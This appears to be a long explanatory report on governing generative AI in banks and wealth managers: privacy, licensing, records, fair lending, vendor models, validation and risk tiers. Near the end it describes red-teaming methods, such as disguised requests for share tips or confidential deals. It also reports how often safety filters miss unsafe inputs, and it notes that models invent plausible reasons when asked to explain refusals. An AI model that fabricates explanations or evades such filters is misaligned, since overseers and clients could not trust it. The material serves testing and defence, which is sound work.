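Gehrmann and colleagues point out that money-laundering laws require financial firms to collect personal documents such as passports and birth certificates, while other laws restrict how firms may use and disclose them. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a firm to collect only the personal data it needs for its purposes, and to use the data only for those purposes. A firm that scanned a passport to verify an identity therefore can't freely use the scan to train a drafting tool. In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act restricts how financial firms share customers' personal information and requires them to protect it.

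The relevant data include what the system creates. Under the OCC's November framework, as Morrison Foerster summarises it, a bank may consider prompts, outputs, logs and embeddings as well as the original documents. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so that search software can compare the passage with a question. Someone with access to the embeddings can sometimes reconstruct part of the text, so a firm should protect embeddings much as it protects the documents.

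Minimisation is often easy to build in. Answering a question about Norvane's revenue requires no client data. A note to the teacher needs her name, but ordinary software can insert it after the model has written the text, so the name never reaches the vendor.

Under the GDPR, people can in many cases require a firm to erase their data. If a system uses retrieval, the firm has to find the file, its passages, their embeddings and any stored answers or backups. This is tedious, but each item is stored in a place the firm can identify.

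A model's weights contain no entry for the teacher that an engineer could erase, because each training document slightly changes a vast number of weights, each of which also reflects a vast number of other documents. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes restricted knowledge as deeply entangled with a model's general abilities, which makes a clean separation impractical without a loss of performance. The paper is about controlling access, but the same entanglement also makes deletion difficult.

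Keeping personal data out of training is simpler than removing it later. The dependable way to remove a record from a trained model is to go back to a version from before the record was used and train again without it. A firm can reduce the retraining by storing its fine-tuning in a small add-on file, called an adapter, and rebuilding only that file. Some methods try to make a model "unlearn" a record without full retraining, but it is difficult to prove that nothing remains.

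### Licensed news and market data

Company filings are easy to use because the SEC publishes them for free. News, analysts' research and live prices usually come under contracts that specify who may see the material and what they may do with it. Real-time data is often very expensive, as Bagattini and colleagues note, so suppliers have good reason to enforce their terms.

A licence that lets 200 advisers read a news service on screen may not let the firm train a model on the articles, send passages to an outside model host or quote them to clients. Some contracts also restrict derived data, meaning figures that a firm calculates from the supplier's figures. Contracts written before 2023 are unlikely to make clear whether such a restriction covers a generated summary.

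Firms usually respond by labelling every passage with its source and permitted uses. The search software can then show a news article to an adviser who asks a question, but exclude it when the same adviser asks for a client note. Labels also help when a licence ends, since the firm can find that supplier's passages and remove them from the index. It can't remove them from a model already trained on them. Old answers that quote the articles may also remain in the logs, so the contract should cover those too.

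### Which records to keep

US brokers must keep copies of the business communications they send and receive, generally for at least three years. Investment advisers must keep written communications about their recommendations and advice for five years. These duties clearly cover the note to the teacher. It is less clear whether they cover the material behind it, such as the prompt, because the rules predate generative models and don't mention prompts.

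| Item | Should the firm keep it? |
|---|---|
| The note the adviser sent | Yes, under the ordinary rules on client communications |
| The client's email that prompted the question | Yes, if it relates to the firm's business or advice |
| The adviser's prompt and the unsent draft | Uncertain; it may depend on their content and on whether staff shared them |
| The passages the search supplied | No rule names them, but they help the firm substantiate a factual claim |
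| Model version, search settings and standing instructions | No rule names them, but without them nobody can reconstruct the answer |

For generated text that a firm uses formally, Shen recommends recording the exact model version, the folders the model drew on and the version of the firm's own software, all of which takes up very little space. FINRA's 2026 oversight report also suggests that brokers consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used. These records won't make a model whose output varies between runs produce the same sentence again, but they let an investigator see that the answer about Norvane came from the wrong column of the right report.

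A log that helps an investigator also creates a new store of sensitive material, because advisers will type details of clients' illnesses, divorces and debts into prompts. The privacy principle is to keep no more of this than necessary. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for records that a law requires the firm to keep. This exception covers the note the adviser sends, but it doesn't justify keeping every discarded draft for as long.

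A sensible system therefore sends final communications to the firm's permanent archive and keeps working logs for a much shorter time, with names removed where possible. It can store a reference to page 41 of an annual report instead of another copy of the page. The logs need their own permission checks, since an engineer who can read every prompt from the merger team has crossed the information barrier. Shen adds that a firm should ask whether it has told users that it saves their prompts, and whether they can opt out.

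### Text that feeds a credit decision

The filings assistant doesn't decide on loans, but a bank may use the same model to summarise loan applications. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, forbid lenders to discriminate on grounds including race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. A blog post by FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, points out that the April guidance left generative AI out of scope but did not remove these prohibitions.

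The prohibition is harder to follow with free text than with a table of numbers. An application letter may mention maternity leave, a church or a first language, and a model's summary can pass these details on to the loan officer. The model may also describe two similar applicants in different tones. In response, lenders often have the model extract only specified facts, such as income and existing debts, and leave the decision to a separate scoring model or an officer. Testers can then change only the name or another revealing detail in an application and compare the results.

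Lenders must also be able to tell a refused applicant the specific main reasons for the refusal. A language model asked to explain a refusal will write a plausible reason, whether or not it is the real one. The reasons should therefore come from the factors that determined the decision, and the model should at most put them into clear language.

Federal policy has moved away from disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be illegal if it burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give such cases low priority, and the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from Regulation B. A lender needs to check which version of Regulation B applies on the date of each decision.

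The law still limits designers after these changes. Lenders may not discriminate intentionally or refuse credit without giving reasons to applicants who are entitled to them. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender over claims that included unequal effects of its automated underwriting. A bank that lends in several states therefore has good reason to keep testing for unequal results.

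### What a bank can't see in a bought model

A bank that buys a model usually can't inspect its training data, its code or the details of how the developer built it. The bank therefore can't rule out that the model learned from licensed articles, or that the bank's test questions were in the training data, which would make the test scores too high. Bagattini and colleagues add that a closed model may answer the same question differently after its developer retrains it.

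In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies address vendor models in general. They accept that a vendor may withhold code, data or methodology, but say the principles of model risk management still apply. Sound practice includes understanding the product's design and development data, validating it with internal or outside experts, and monitoring its results. A bank that customises the product should document and justify its changes. A bank can apply these practices to a generative model only by analogy, but it probably has no better starting point.

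The bank can test the model's output without access to its weights. For example, it can give the model the right Norvane table and check whether it takes the figure from the correct column. These tests can't show what the model learned in training, so the bank relies on the vendor's documents and contractual promises for that.

### Contracts, while the guidance changes

The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC in June 2023, covers all vendors, including those that sell language models. Under the guidance, a bank remains responsible for work it outsources. The guidance also lists subjects for vendor contracts, including performance, confidentiality, rights to the bank's data, subcontractors and termination.

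For a generative system, the resulting terms on version changes, data use and exit need particular care. The bank can ask for a named version that stays fixed, notice before the vendor retires it, and time to test its successor. It needs monitoring to detect changes the vendor doesn't announce. The contract should also specify whether the vendor may train on prompts and answers, how long and where it stores them, and which subcontractors can read them. The exit terms should let the bank export its documents and logs in a usable form before the vendor deletes its copies. Otherwise the bank could lose records that it must keep for years.

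A small bank may not get all of this. The 2023 guidance acknowledges that banks can have limited negotiating power (Davis Polk, 2023). In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), trade groups wrote that service providers' market power was growing but saw no need for large-scale changes to the guidance.

The agencies proposed a replacement anyway, in September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the draft drops the lists of factors to consider in contract negotiations and would have examiners consider a bank's "reasonable judgment" about its risks. The agencies accept that a young vendor may be unable to share some of the information a bank requests, if other factors make up for this. The bank would remain liable for what the vendor does on its behalf in regulated activities.

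A large bank with its own lawyers loses little if the lists disappear, but a community bank may have used them as its checklist. However, the draft also recognises joint arrangements in which several institutions work together on vendor risk. Ten small banks could, for example, pay for one thorough test of a model they all use. Both the draft and the 2023 text are non-binding. The comment period runs until 16 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and the agencies plan to withdraw the 2023 text only once the new one is final.

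### Three designs for the filings assistant

The wealth manager could download a model's weights and fine-tune them in-house. It could connect a vendor's model to its own filings and search software, as in the example so far. Or it could buy a finished product that the vendor runs entirely.

| Constraint | Fine-tuned in-house model | Vendor's model with the firm's own retrieval | Vendor's finished product |
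|---|---|---|---|
| Information barriers | Open only to people who may read every training document | The firm's search software checks each document for each user | The firm relies on the vendor's checks and has to test them |
| Deleting personal data | Retrain without the record | Delete the file, passages and embeddings, and have the vendor delete its logs | The vendor deletes, and the firm needs proof |
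| Licensed news and data | Needs training rights; hard to undo when the licence ends | Needs the right to send passages to the vendor; the firm can remove them later | The vendor may hold the licences, which may not cover client notes |
| Records | The firm controls all logs | The firm can log prompts, passages and answers itself | The firm gets what the product can export |
| Fair lending, if it reused the system for credit | Past decisions in the training data can pass on old bias | The firm chooses which facts reach the model | The firm may not see which facts reach the model |
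| What the firm can inspect | Its own training documents and the weights, but often not the original training data | Documents and search, but not the model | Mostly the answers |
| Version changes | The firm decides | The vendor changes the model, within the contract | The vendor may change the model, search and instructions together |
| Exit | No vendor to leave, but the firm needs staff to maintain the model | Replace the model and keep the rest, after new tests | Export the records and start again |

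The vendor's model with the firm's own retrieval looks like the best fit for this assistant. The firm can replace the model, and it controls the documents and permissions, which carry most of the legal risk. A firm with five advisers and no engineers might reasonably buy the finished product instead, if it uses only public filings and keeps client data out.

Bhatt and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning embeds specialist knowledge more effectively than retrieval, though they see the two as complementary. Fine-tuning can also lower running costs because each question needs less accompanying text. Few firms had fine-tuned a model by June 2024. In a workshop poll that month by Bagattini and colleagues, 18% of the 32 respondents said their organisation used a model it had built or customised itself, and 66% said it used an outside model unmodified. The poll is small and old, and customising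 has become easier since.

Bhatt and colleagues' strict access rule still allows a firm to combine fine-tuning with retrieval. Under the rule, a model trained on internal documents shouldn't write a note for a client, because the client is outside the firm. The firm could instead use a model that it has fine-tuned only on public filings, perhaps to read their tables more accurately, and supply the current figures through retrieval.

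## Who reviews a system before launch, and what do they check?

Suppose the wealth manager chooses the vendor's model with its own retrieval. The advisory business still needs permission to use this design. After the April 2026 guidance left generative AI out, American Banker argued that every existing control function has to govern it, including procurement, legal, records management and internal audit. Each function asks for different evidence, and several can stop a launch. A full review goes roughly in the order below, though firms often merge steps for simple tools.

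### The purpose statement and the inventory

The business owner, here the head of the advisory business, first writes down what the assistant is for. Under the OCC's November framework, as Morrison Foerster describes it, a bank may record what a system should and should not do, who may use it, which data it can access, what actions it can take, and when a person must review its output or suspend the system.

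For the filings assistant, the statement might allow questions about the annual and quarterly reports of listed US companies, and draft notes that an adviser checks. It might forbid recommending a share, judging whether an investment suits a client, or sending anything that an adviser hasn't checked. The statement needs to list forbidden uses because a language model, unlike a credit-scoring model, will attempt almost any task, including writing to a client about her shares.

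A risk officer can send back a statement that nobody could test, such as "improve adviser productivity". If the owner and the officer disagree about one use, the simplest solution is to leave that use out and let the owner propose it separately later.

The firm then adds the assistant to its inventory, the list of its models and AI systems. The entry lists the owner, vendor, model version, data sources and users. The inventory manager can refuse an entry that has no named owner, and the firm can enforce this by blocking access to live data for any system without an inventory number. If departments disagree about who owns a shared tool, the executive above them decides, and the tool stays on hold until then.

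Examiners have started to rely on such lists. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun using routine examinations to ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, such as lending and sanctions screening. A complete list is harder to compile for generative systems than for older models. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, points out that these systems are used in departments that have never used models before and whose staff may not think of themselves as model owners.

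### Choosing the risk tier

A higher risk tier means more review, so the business has a reason to argue for a low one. The OCC suggests that banks may base the tier on the consequences of failure, how much agency they give the system and how closely people oversee it. The framework's other factors include reversibility and data sensitivity. The wealth manager isn't a national bank, but the same factors work for its two possible versions of the assistant.

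| Factor | Internal version: advisers ask questions, and nothing goes to clients | Client-facing version: clients ask questions in the firm's app |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a wrong figure | An adviser may repeat it in a meeting | A client may buy or sell shares because of it |
| Reversibility | The adviser can correct it with a phone call | The firm can correct the answer, but the trade usually stands |
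| Autonomy | The assistant informs a trained person, who decides what to do | The assistant gives every answer straight to the client |
| Data sensitivity | Public filings | Public filings, and whatever clients type about their savings, health or debts |
| Human oversight | The adviser can open the filing before using the answer | Nobody at the firm reads the answer first |
| Tier | Middle | High |

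The original plan, in which the assistant drafts notes and an adviser approves each one, falls between these versions. A cautious risk officer would put it in the high tier until the firm has evidence that advisers catch wrong figures.

A system's technical sophistication is a poor guide to its tier. A simple mail-merge script with no AI could put the wrong revenue figure into 5,000 client letters, which would do more harm than an advanced model's error in a summary that one analyst checks. Complexity still matters because it makes errors harder to find, and the Federal Reserve and the other agencies count it towards a model's inherent risk in SR 26-2. It is probably more useful for deciding which tests to run than for judging how much a failure would matter.

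Some firms score each factor and add up the points, which can hide a serious danger. Suppose a firm scores five factors from 1 to 3 and puts totals of 12 or more in the high tier. An agent that pays suppliers might score 3 for consequence, 3 for irreversibility, 2 for autonomy, 1 for data sensitivity and 2 for weak oversight. The total is 11, so the agent is placed in the middle tier even though the firm may never recover a wrong payment. The firm would prevent this with a rule that puts a system in the high tier if its consequences could be both severe and irreversible, whatever its total.

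A risk tier can also be too broad. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) compares under-classification in risk management to AAA-rated debt in the early 2000s, when markets and regulators treated very different securities as equally safe. A firm that labels every internal assistant "low risk" could make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

If the business and the risk officer disagree about the tier, the higher one should apply until the approval committee decides. Otherwise the assistant could go through a light review before the committee has decided whether it needs a full one.

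### Tests by the developers

The engineers test the assistant first, ideally with a few advisers who know what people will ask. The head of engineering should ask to see the questions, the expected answers, every failure, and the exact versions of the model, instructions and document index. For Norvane Tools, the engineers would ask for each year's revenue separately, and include questions about other companies whose tables put the oldest year first.

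The Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (October 2025) presented findings from a review of how banks govern AI and machine-learning models. The review found that firms often test models on carefully cleaned data and then use them in much messier conditions, which makes the test results too optimistic. The filings assistant's tests should therefore include scanned reports, misspelt company names and figures that a company later restated.

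The head of engineering can refuse to hand over an assistant that fails too often. If the business insists on going ahead, the list of known failures should go to the validators along with the system.

### What independent validators can and can't check

Validators review the system next. Effective challenge requires them to find faults and have the standing to get them fixed before launch. If a junior analyst discovers that the assistant reads the wrong column but can't get this fixed in time, the review has failed.

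Reviewers don't always need a separate department to be independent. SR 26-2 states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the bank's organisation chart. A smaller firm could use engineers from another team or hire outside specialists, as long as their pay doesn't depend on the launch.

The agencies divide validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Each part fits a generative system differently.

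Conceptual soundness concerns the design. For a credit-loss model, validators would examine the assumptions, the choice of data and the reasons for the method. They can do the same for much of the filings assistant, including how it splits a report into passages, whether tables keep their column headings after the split, and the standing instructions for when no passage contains an answer. They can also ask whether a database would be better at reporting revenue. The Bank of England notes that simpler techniques may be more reliable where the gains from AI are small.

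The vendor's model itself is hard to inspect in this way, and even access to its weights wouldn't show the validators why it chose $4.68 billion. Asking the model doesn't help much either because, as Breeden explains, a request for an explanation is a new query, and the model generates the reply in the same way as the original answer. SR 26-2 offers a partial solution, since the agencies accept that comparing a model with others may be more practical than examining its theory. The validators could give the same 500 questions and passages to two other models and investigate where the answers differ. Agreement wouldn't prove an answer right, because models can share a weakness in reading tables.

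Software that estimates how much each input contributed to a result may also mislead. The Bank of England warned that common tools of this kind rank inputs wrongly when inputs are correlated. Its research concerned models that make predictions from data, but words in an annual report are closely related too, so validators have reason to be careful with similar tools for text.

Outcomes analysis, the comparison with real results, works well for Norvane's 2025 revenue because the report contains one correct figure. It works less well for a summary because many different summaries could be acceptable. Validators can instead check whether the report supports each statement in the summary and whether the summary leaves out anything an adviser would need. These checks require some judgment, so validators need written criteria before they see the answers.

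Validators also need to repeat questions because answers vary between runs. Breeden recommends concentrating on testing stability with unusual questions and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. Breeden adds that validators must test the system exactly as users will use it. Switching on step-by-step reasoning to see how the system reaches an answer may change the answer.

Ongoing monitoring starts only once people use the assistant, so before launch the validators can check only whether the plan for it is good enough. The plan should include measures, limits and someone with the authority to switch the assistant off. It should also say what advisers will do if the assistant is switched off. These advisers could go back to opening the filings themselves, but a call centre that has replaced its staff with a chatbot has no such easy fallback.

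Breeden, who heads an analytics company, argues that monitoring should replace validation as the main control, partly because generative systems keep learning in use. This overstates how much they change, because a fixed version of a model doesn't learn from users' questions, although the vendor may replace it and the documents it uses may change. But Breeden's other reason applies to fixed versions too. No test set contains everything that 200 advisers will ask, so a good result before launch can't rule out failures on new questions. Breeden thinks traditional validation suits retrieval systems better than general chatbots, because a retrieval system's answers should come from a known set of documents.

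After testing, the validators can recommend approval, oppose it, or limit the assistant to the uses their tests support. For example, they might approve it for questions about annual reports but not for client notes. The business owner answers each finding in writing, and the committee settles any remaining disputes.

### What the specialists look for

Other departments can work at the same time as the validators. The table shows one way the wealth manager might divide the work.

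| Reviewer | Evidence the reviewer asks for | What the reviewer can refuse | If the business disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Sample client notes, and the procedure for supervising them | Notes that omit risks, or that nobody supervises | The chief compliance officer decides; a committee can't waive a binding rule |
| Legal | Data licences, the vendor contract and the wording of disclosures | Sending licensed news to the vendor without the right to do so | The general counsel decides what is lawful; executives may accept a commercial risk |
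| Privacy | A map of where client data goes and how long it stays there | Client names in prompts, or logs with no deletion date | The privacy officer records the objection, and a senior executive answers it |
| Security | Results of access tests from several staff accounts, and of simulated attacks | A connection to client files until engineers fix a leak | The security chief may allow a short exception with extra controls |
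| Vendor risk | The vendor's own tests, past incidents, subcontractors and exit terms | A vendor that changes model versions without notice | The contract's owner finds another supplier or proposes a fallback |

The vendor review may be the hardest to complete. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body that develops security standards for finance, has proposed an AI "bill of materials". Its comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describe this as a way to track the components, dependencies and data sources behind each use of AI. If a flaw was found in a widely used model, a firm with such a list could quickly find every affected tool. A vendor would still have to disclose what its product contains and keep the list up to date.

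### Approval with conditions, then a pilot

The approval committee usually includes senior people from business, risk, compliance and technology. It should see the proposed tier, the validation report, the specialists' objections and any unfixed failures. It can approve the assistant, reject it or attach conditions.

For the filings assistant, the committee might allow questions about US annual reports but postpone client notes for three months. It might require every figure to appear next to its row and column headings, so that an adviser can see that $4.68 billion is the 2024 figure. It could also make the approval expire after six months unless the assistant's owner brings new results. Each condition needs an owner and a date so that someone checks it.

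If the committee overrules a validator, the executive responsible should sign for the decision and give reasons. SR 26-2 says documentation helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. Internal audit usually stays out of the decision so it can later judge whether the process worked.

SR 26-2 also allows for urgent cases in which a bank uses a model before validation is complete. The bank would then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and restrict or closely monitor its use. A limited pilot can work the same way, but it shouldn't turn into a launch without validation.

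Suppose 20 advisers each ask the assistant 10 questions a day for 20 working days. That gives 4,000 answers, enough to reveal common problems such as confusing instructions. An error that occurs once in 2,000 answers would appear about twice on average, with a 14% chance of not appearing at all. If all 200 advisers used the assistant at the same rate, that error would occur about once a working day. The committee should therefore treat a pilot with no reported errors as weak evidence that rare errors are absent, especially if nobody checked the answers against the filings.

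The pilot's sponsor presents the results, and the committee decides whether to extend access. The committee can also end the project. If the sponsor and the risk officer disagree about what the results mean, the firm can run the pilot for longer without adding users.

### Which changes reopen the review

The approval covers the version of the assistant that the reviewers checked. The firm should decide before launch which later changes need another review, because people who want a change tend to see it as minor.

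| Change | What could go wrong | What the firm should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: engineers limit answers to 50 words | The model drops a risk or a unit such as "millions" | The developers' tests, and a validator's sample of client notes |
| Model version: the vendor replaces the model | Questions that worked before may fail | All tests, the validation of important uses and the vendor review |
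| Data source: the firm adds German company reports | The system misreads "4,12", which means 4.12 in German | Tests of search and tables, and a legal review of the source |
| User group: clients get access | People without training rely on the answers | The whole review, starting with the purpose and the tier |

The Bank of England recommends tracking the cumulative effect of changes that are immaterial on their own, so that a model doesn't drift from the version that reviewers approved. For instance, a firm could rerun the full test set after every ten small edits to the prompt, even if no single edit required it. The Bank also suggests clear numerical triggers for revalidating a model when its performance falls.

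Engineers should be able to act without committee approval only if the assistant starts giving dangerous answers. They should then be able to switch it off or restore the last approved version at once, because the faulty assistant would keep running while they waited.

### Trials with a regulator watching

Some regulators let firms try out generative systems before launch. The HKMA, Hong Kong's banking supervisor, runs a GenA.I. Sandbox with Cyberport, a government-owned technology centre that supplies the computing power. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025), an HKMA letter to all banks, describes it as a "risk-controlled environment" for developing and testing new uses.

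The first group had 10 banks and 15 uses. In results published in October 2025, the HKMA reported that preparing reports of suspicious transactions took 30% to 80% less time, according to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*. Processing a document took about five minutes instead of a day, and producing a risk assessment took 60% less time.

These figures measure speed, and a suspicious-transaction report prepared in half the time could still name the wrong customer. In the full report, HKMA (2025) notes that the banks also tried several ways to reduce hallucination and identified practical ones that worked in the trials. The participants volunteered and the HKMA selected their projects, so the results may be better than an ordinary bank would achieve.

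The HKMA chose 27 uses from more than 60 proposals for the second group, which involves 20 banks and 14 technology partners, according to AASTOCKS. The banks include HSBC, Standard Chartered and several much smaller ones, and their trials were due to begin in early 2026. The Digital Policy Office's *Accelerating A.I. Innovation* describes a shift from finding out what the technology can do to making it secure and reliable. Some banks are also exploring how to use one AI system to check another.

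In Britain, the FCA offers AI Live Testing to firms that are close to launching a system. FCA staff and Advai, a company that specialises in testing AI, help the firms, but the firms remain responsible for following the rules. In December 2025, the FCA named the first participants, including NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows. Testing had only just begun, so there were no results yet.

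In a supervised trial, a firm gets early questions from people who know the rules. The trial doesn't replace the firm's own validation, because the regulator takes no responsibility for the system and the firm may later connect the system to different documents or users.

### How well banks carry out these reviews

The evidence on validation practice comes mostly from discussions among specialists. In October 2025, the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) brought together heads of model risk from 10 British banks and building societies. They described gaps in how their firms classify, list, monitor and validate AI models. Ten institutions can't represent the whole industry, and Oliver Wyman has an interest in finding these problems because it advises banks on them. But the participants were describing weaknesses in their own departments, which makes the account more credible.

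The Bank of England's review, presented in the same month, found similar problems. Some banks didn't follow their own policy of rating every AI model as at least medium complexity, and their inventories listed AI models as low. Others said that monitoring depended on a model's tier but set no numerical limits. The review covered AI and machine learning in general, so it doesn't show how often generative systems had these faults.

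### Is layered review too slow?

In an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, the Bank Policy Institute (BPI), which represents large US banks, argued that the 2011 model risk guidance was holding back useful AI and delaying approval of new or updated tools by up to nine months, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025). The BPI wanted regulators to exempt lower-risk models from burdensome independent validation and to make clear that writing assistants and search in everyday language need not follow the model risk rules. It also asked supervisors to look at real-world outcomes instead of procedural checklists, as FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"* reports.

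Part of this complaint is convincing. Nine months is a long time to review a tool when a newer version of its underlying model may come out before the review ends. Delay can also do harm, for example if a bank is waiting for software that detects fraud, and it may tempt staff to use public chatbots that nobody has reviewed. Long documentation can be worthless, as the contradictory inventories in Britain show. In later comments to the Financial Stability Board, BPI and IIB (the Institute of International Bankers) warned that rigid AI checklists would draw risk staff away from more important work.

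The figure of "up to nine months" is the longest delay reported by the BPI, a lobby group that wanted the guidance narrowed, not an average. It also doesn't separate the time validators spent finding faults from the time files spent waiting. The agencies have since removed generative AI from the guidance, so banks that still take nine months will find it harder to attribute the delay to the 2011 letter.

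Exempting whole types of tool would also conflict with tiering by consequence. The BPI wanted to exempt search in everyday language, which includes the filings assistant, but that assistant can lead an adviser to give a client false information. A search tool for the staff canteen's menus needs no validation because a wrong answer would do little harm.

Senior model risk executives at US banks opposed the BPI's call to repeal the 2011 letter and wanted consistent supervision and audit, according to Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. They have an interest too, since the letter gave their departments much of their authority. But they see faults that developers miss, and if the letter were repealed, they would have to argue for delaying a launch without its support.

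The BPI prefers measured outcomes, which is a good reason to keep independent testing, because someone has to choose the questions, decide what counts as an error and report the result. Even an honest team will be tempted to choose easy questions if its bonus depends on the launch. For the internal version of the filings assistant, one validator with a good test set might need only a few weeks, while privacy and security staff work in parallel. The version that answers clients directly should get a longer review, and the firm could save time by cutting forms before it cuts any tests.

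## What counts as an unacceptable answer, and do automatic filters catch it?

The approval committee can forbid the filings assistant to recommend shares, but the model will still try to recommend them if someone asks. Firms therefore often add guardrails, which are separate filters that check each question before it reaches the model, or each answer before it reaches the user, and flag or block forbidden text. Many guardrails are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. How useful they are in finance depends on what their developers counted as unsafe.

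### Why general safety categories miss financial harm

Guardrail developers usually start from harms that concern the general public, such as violence, weapons, illegal drugs and self-harm. The question "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies) fits none of these. A friend could answer it freely, but if a broker's chatbot answers yes, the broker may have made a recommendation, which has to be in the client's best interest. The chatbot may have no information about the client's debts or plans.

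*Between the Lines* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes investment advice under US rules as typically a personalised recommendation to buy, sell or hold particular securities. Recognising it takes context and expert judgment, so a filter that looks for words such as "buy" will miss much of it. For example, if a chatbot tells a client that many people her age keep 60% of their savings in shares, she could reasonably take that as a suggestion.

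Whether an answer is acceptable also depends on who runs the system. Gehrmann and colleagues, who work at the data and software company Bloomberg, point out that many buy-side firms give advice as their core business, while a software vendor that does so can accidentally become an adviser. At the wealth manager, human advisers may recommend SPY to a client, but the assistant's purpose statement rules that out for the assistant.

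General filters can also flag legitimate questions. For example, an analyst may need to know whether a company has used child labour or faced class actions. Gehrmann and colleagues note that such questions could violate many general safety lists, although people who know finance would consider them appropriate.

### Bloomberg's list of risks

In April 2025, Gehrmann and colleagues published a list of 14 categories of risky content for investment firms and their suppliers. Four of the categories concern finance most directly.

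| Category | What it covers | An example from Bloomberg | How it might arise with the filings assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Advice to buy, sell or hold; price forecasts; suggested brokers or trading partners | "Who is the best broker-dealer?" | A client note suggests buying more Norvane shares |
| Misconduct | Use of non-public information, coordination between market participants, market manipulation, bribery | A request for consultants who could get the user access to a company's trading desk | An adviser asks which shares a rival fund has been asking about |
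| Confidential disclosure | Sensitive business or personal information that isn't public | A question about products a company has not yet announced | An answer quotes a memo about a planned takeover of Norvane |
| Counterfactual narrative | Text built on a false or fictional premise | A question that assumes a named person caused the opioid crisis | An adviser asks why Norvane's sales rose in 2025, and the assistant explains growth that never happened |

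The last category does not prohibit business hypotheticals. An adviser can ask what a 10% rise in steel prices would do to Norvane's profits, because the rise is clearly imaginary.

Eight further categories are more familiar: defamation, discrimination, offensive language, personal data, irrelevant text, non-financial advice, attempts to override the system's instructions, and "social media headline risk", which covers violent, criminal or otherwise embarrassing content. The remaining two are placeholders for rules specific to a country or product.

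A filter may need to read the question to judge the answer. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of an answer that a certain company "is great at that". It looks harmless on its own, but the user had asked which accounting firm would help to avoid audits.

The list doesn't cover every kind of bad answer. A filter that checks only the text can't detect that $4.68 billion is Norvane's revenue for the wrong year, so factual accuracy needs separate tests. The list also leaves out dangers to the market as a whole, such as many firms relying on one model that is biased towards certain shares.

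### Looking for bad answers on purpose

Ordinary use may produce forbidden answers too rarely for a short pilot to reveal them. Red-teaming finds them faster because testers deliberately try to make the system produce forbidden or wrong output. For the filings assistant, one tester might play a client who wants a share tip, and another an employee curious about a confidential deal. Some testers should play hurried, honest users, who can cause a violation by accident.

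Gehrmann and colleagues used data from four red-teaming events. The testers worked on complete question-answering systems that retrieved news and company filings, so they tested the search and any existing controls along with the model. The group included specialists in security, AI engineering and finance, all trained in the risk categories and in red-teaming. This mix is useful because a security specialist may know how to disguise a request that someone from finance knows would do damage.

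Gehrmann and colleagues recommend turning red-team attempts into a fixed set of tests that engineers can rerun after each change. The set becomes less informative as engineers fix the faults it covers, so firms still need people to look for new ones.

The four events produced 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs. At least three trained annotators labelled each example and the majority decided, except for 2,337 examples that two experts labelled without detailed instructions. Together, the annotators and experts judged 5,898 inputs (57%) and 772 outputs (11%) unsafe. The shares differ partly because a system can give an acceptable answer to an unacceptable question. In other cases, a built-in control or a technical fault prevented any answer. The outputs in the test had therefore already passed some defences, which may have made the unsafe ones harder to spot.

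Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that the systems ought to answer. A good filter should flag none of them.

### How four filters performed

Gehrmann and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3, Nvidia's AEGIS and Google's ShieldGemma. They first ran each filter with its developer's own list of harms, then added descriptions of the missing financial categories to its instructions without retraining it.

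Recall is the share of unsafe items that a filter catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe. The last column gives the false-positive rate on the 649 ordinary questions.

| Filter and setting | Recall, inputs | Precision, inputs | Recall, outputs | Precision, outputs | Ordinary questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, default | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0% |
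| Llama Guard 3, default | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.2% |
| AEGIS, default | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma, default | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard, expanded | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, expanded | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 5.2% |
| AEGIS, expanded | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, expanded | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 32.8% |

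Even the best filter missed 78% of unsafe inputs with its default settings. When given descriptions of the financial categories, Llama Guard 3 caught almost nothing more but flagged 5.2% of ordinary questions, up from 0.2%. ShieldGemma improved most, to a recall of 0.35, but also flagged about 213 of the 649 ordinary questions. When it checked outputs, more than four in five of its alarms were false.

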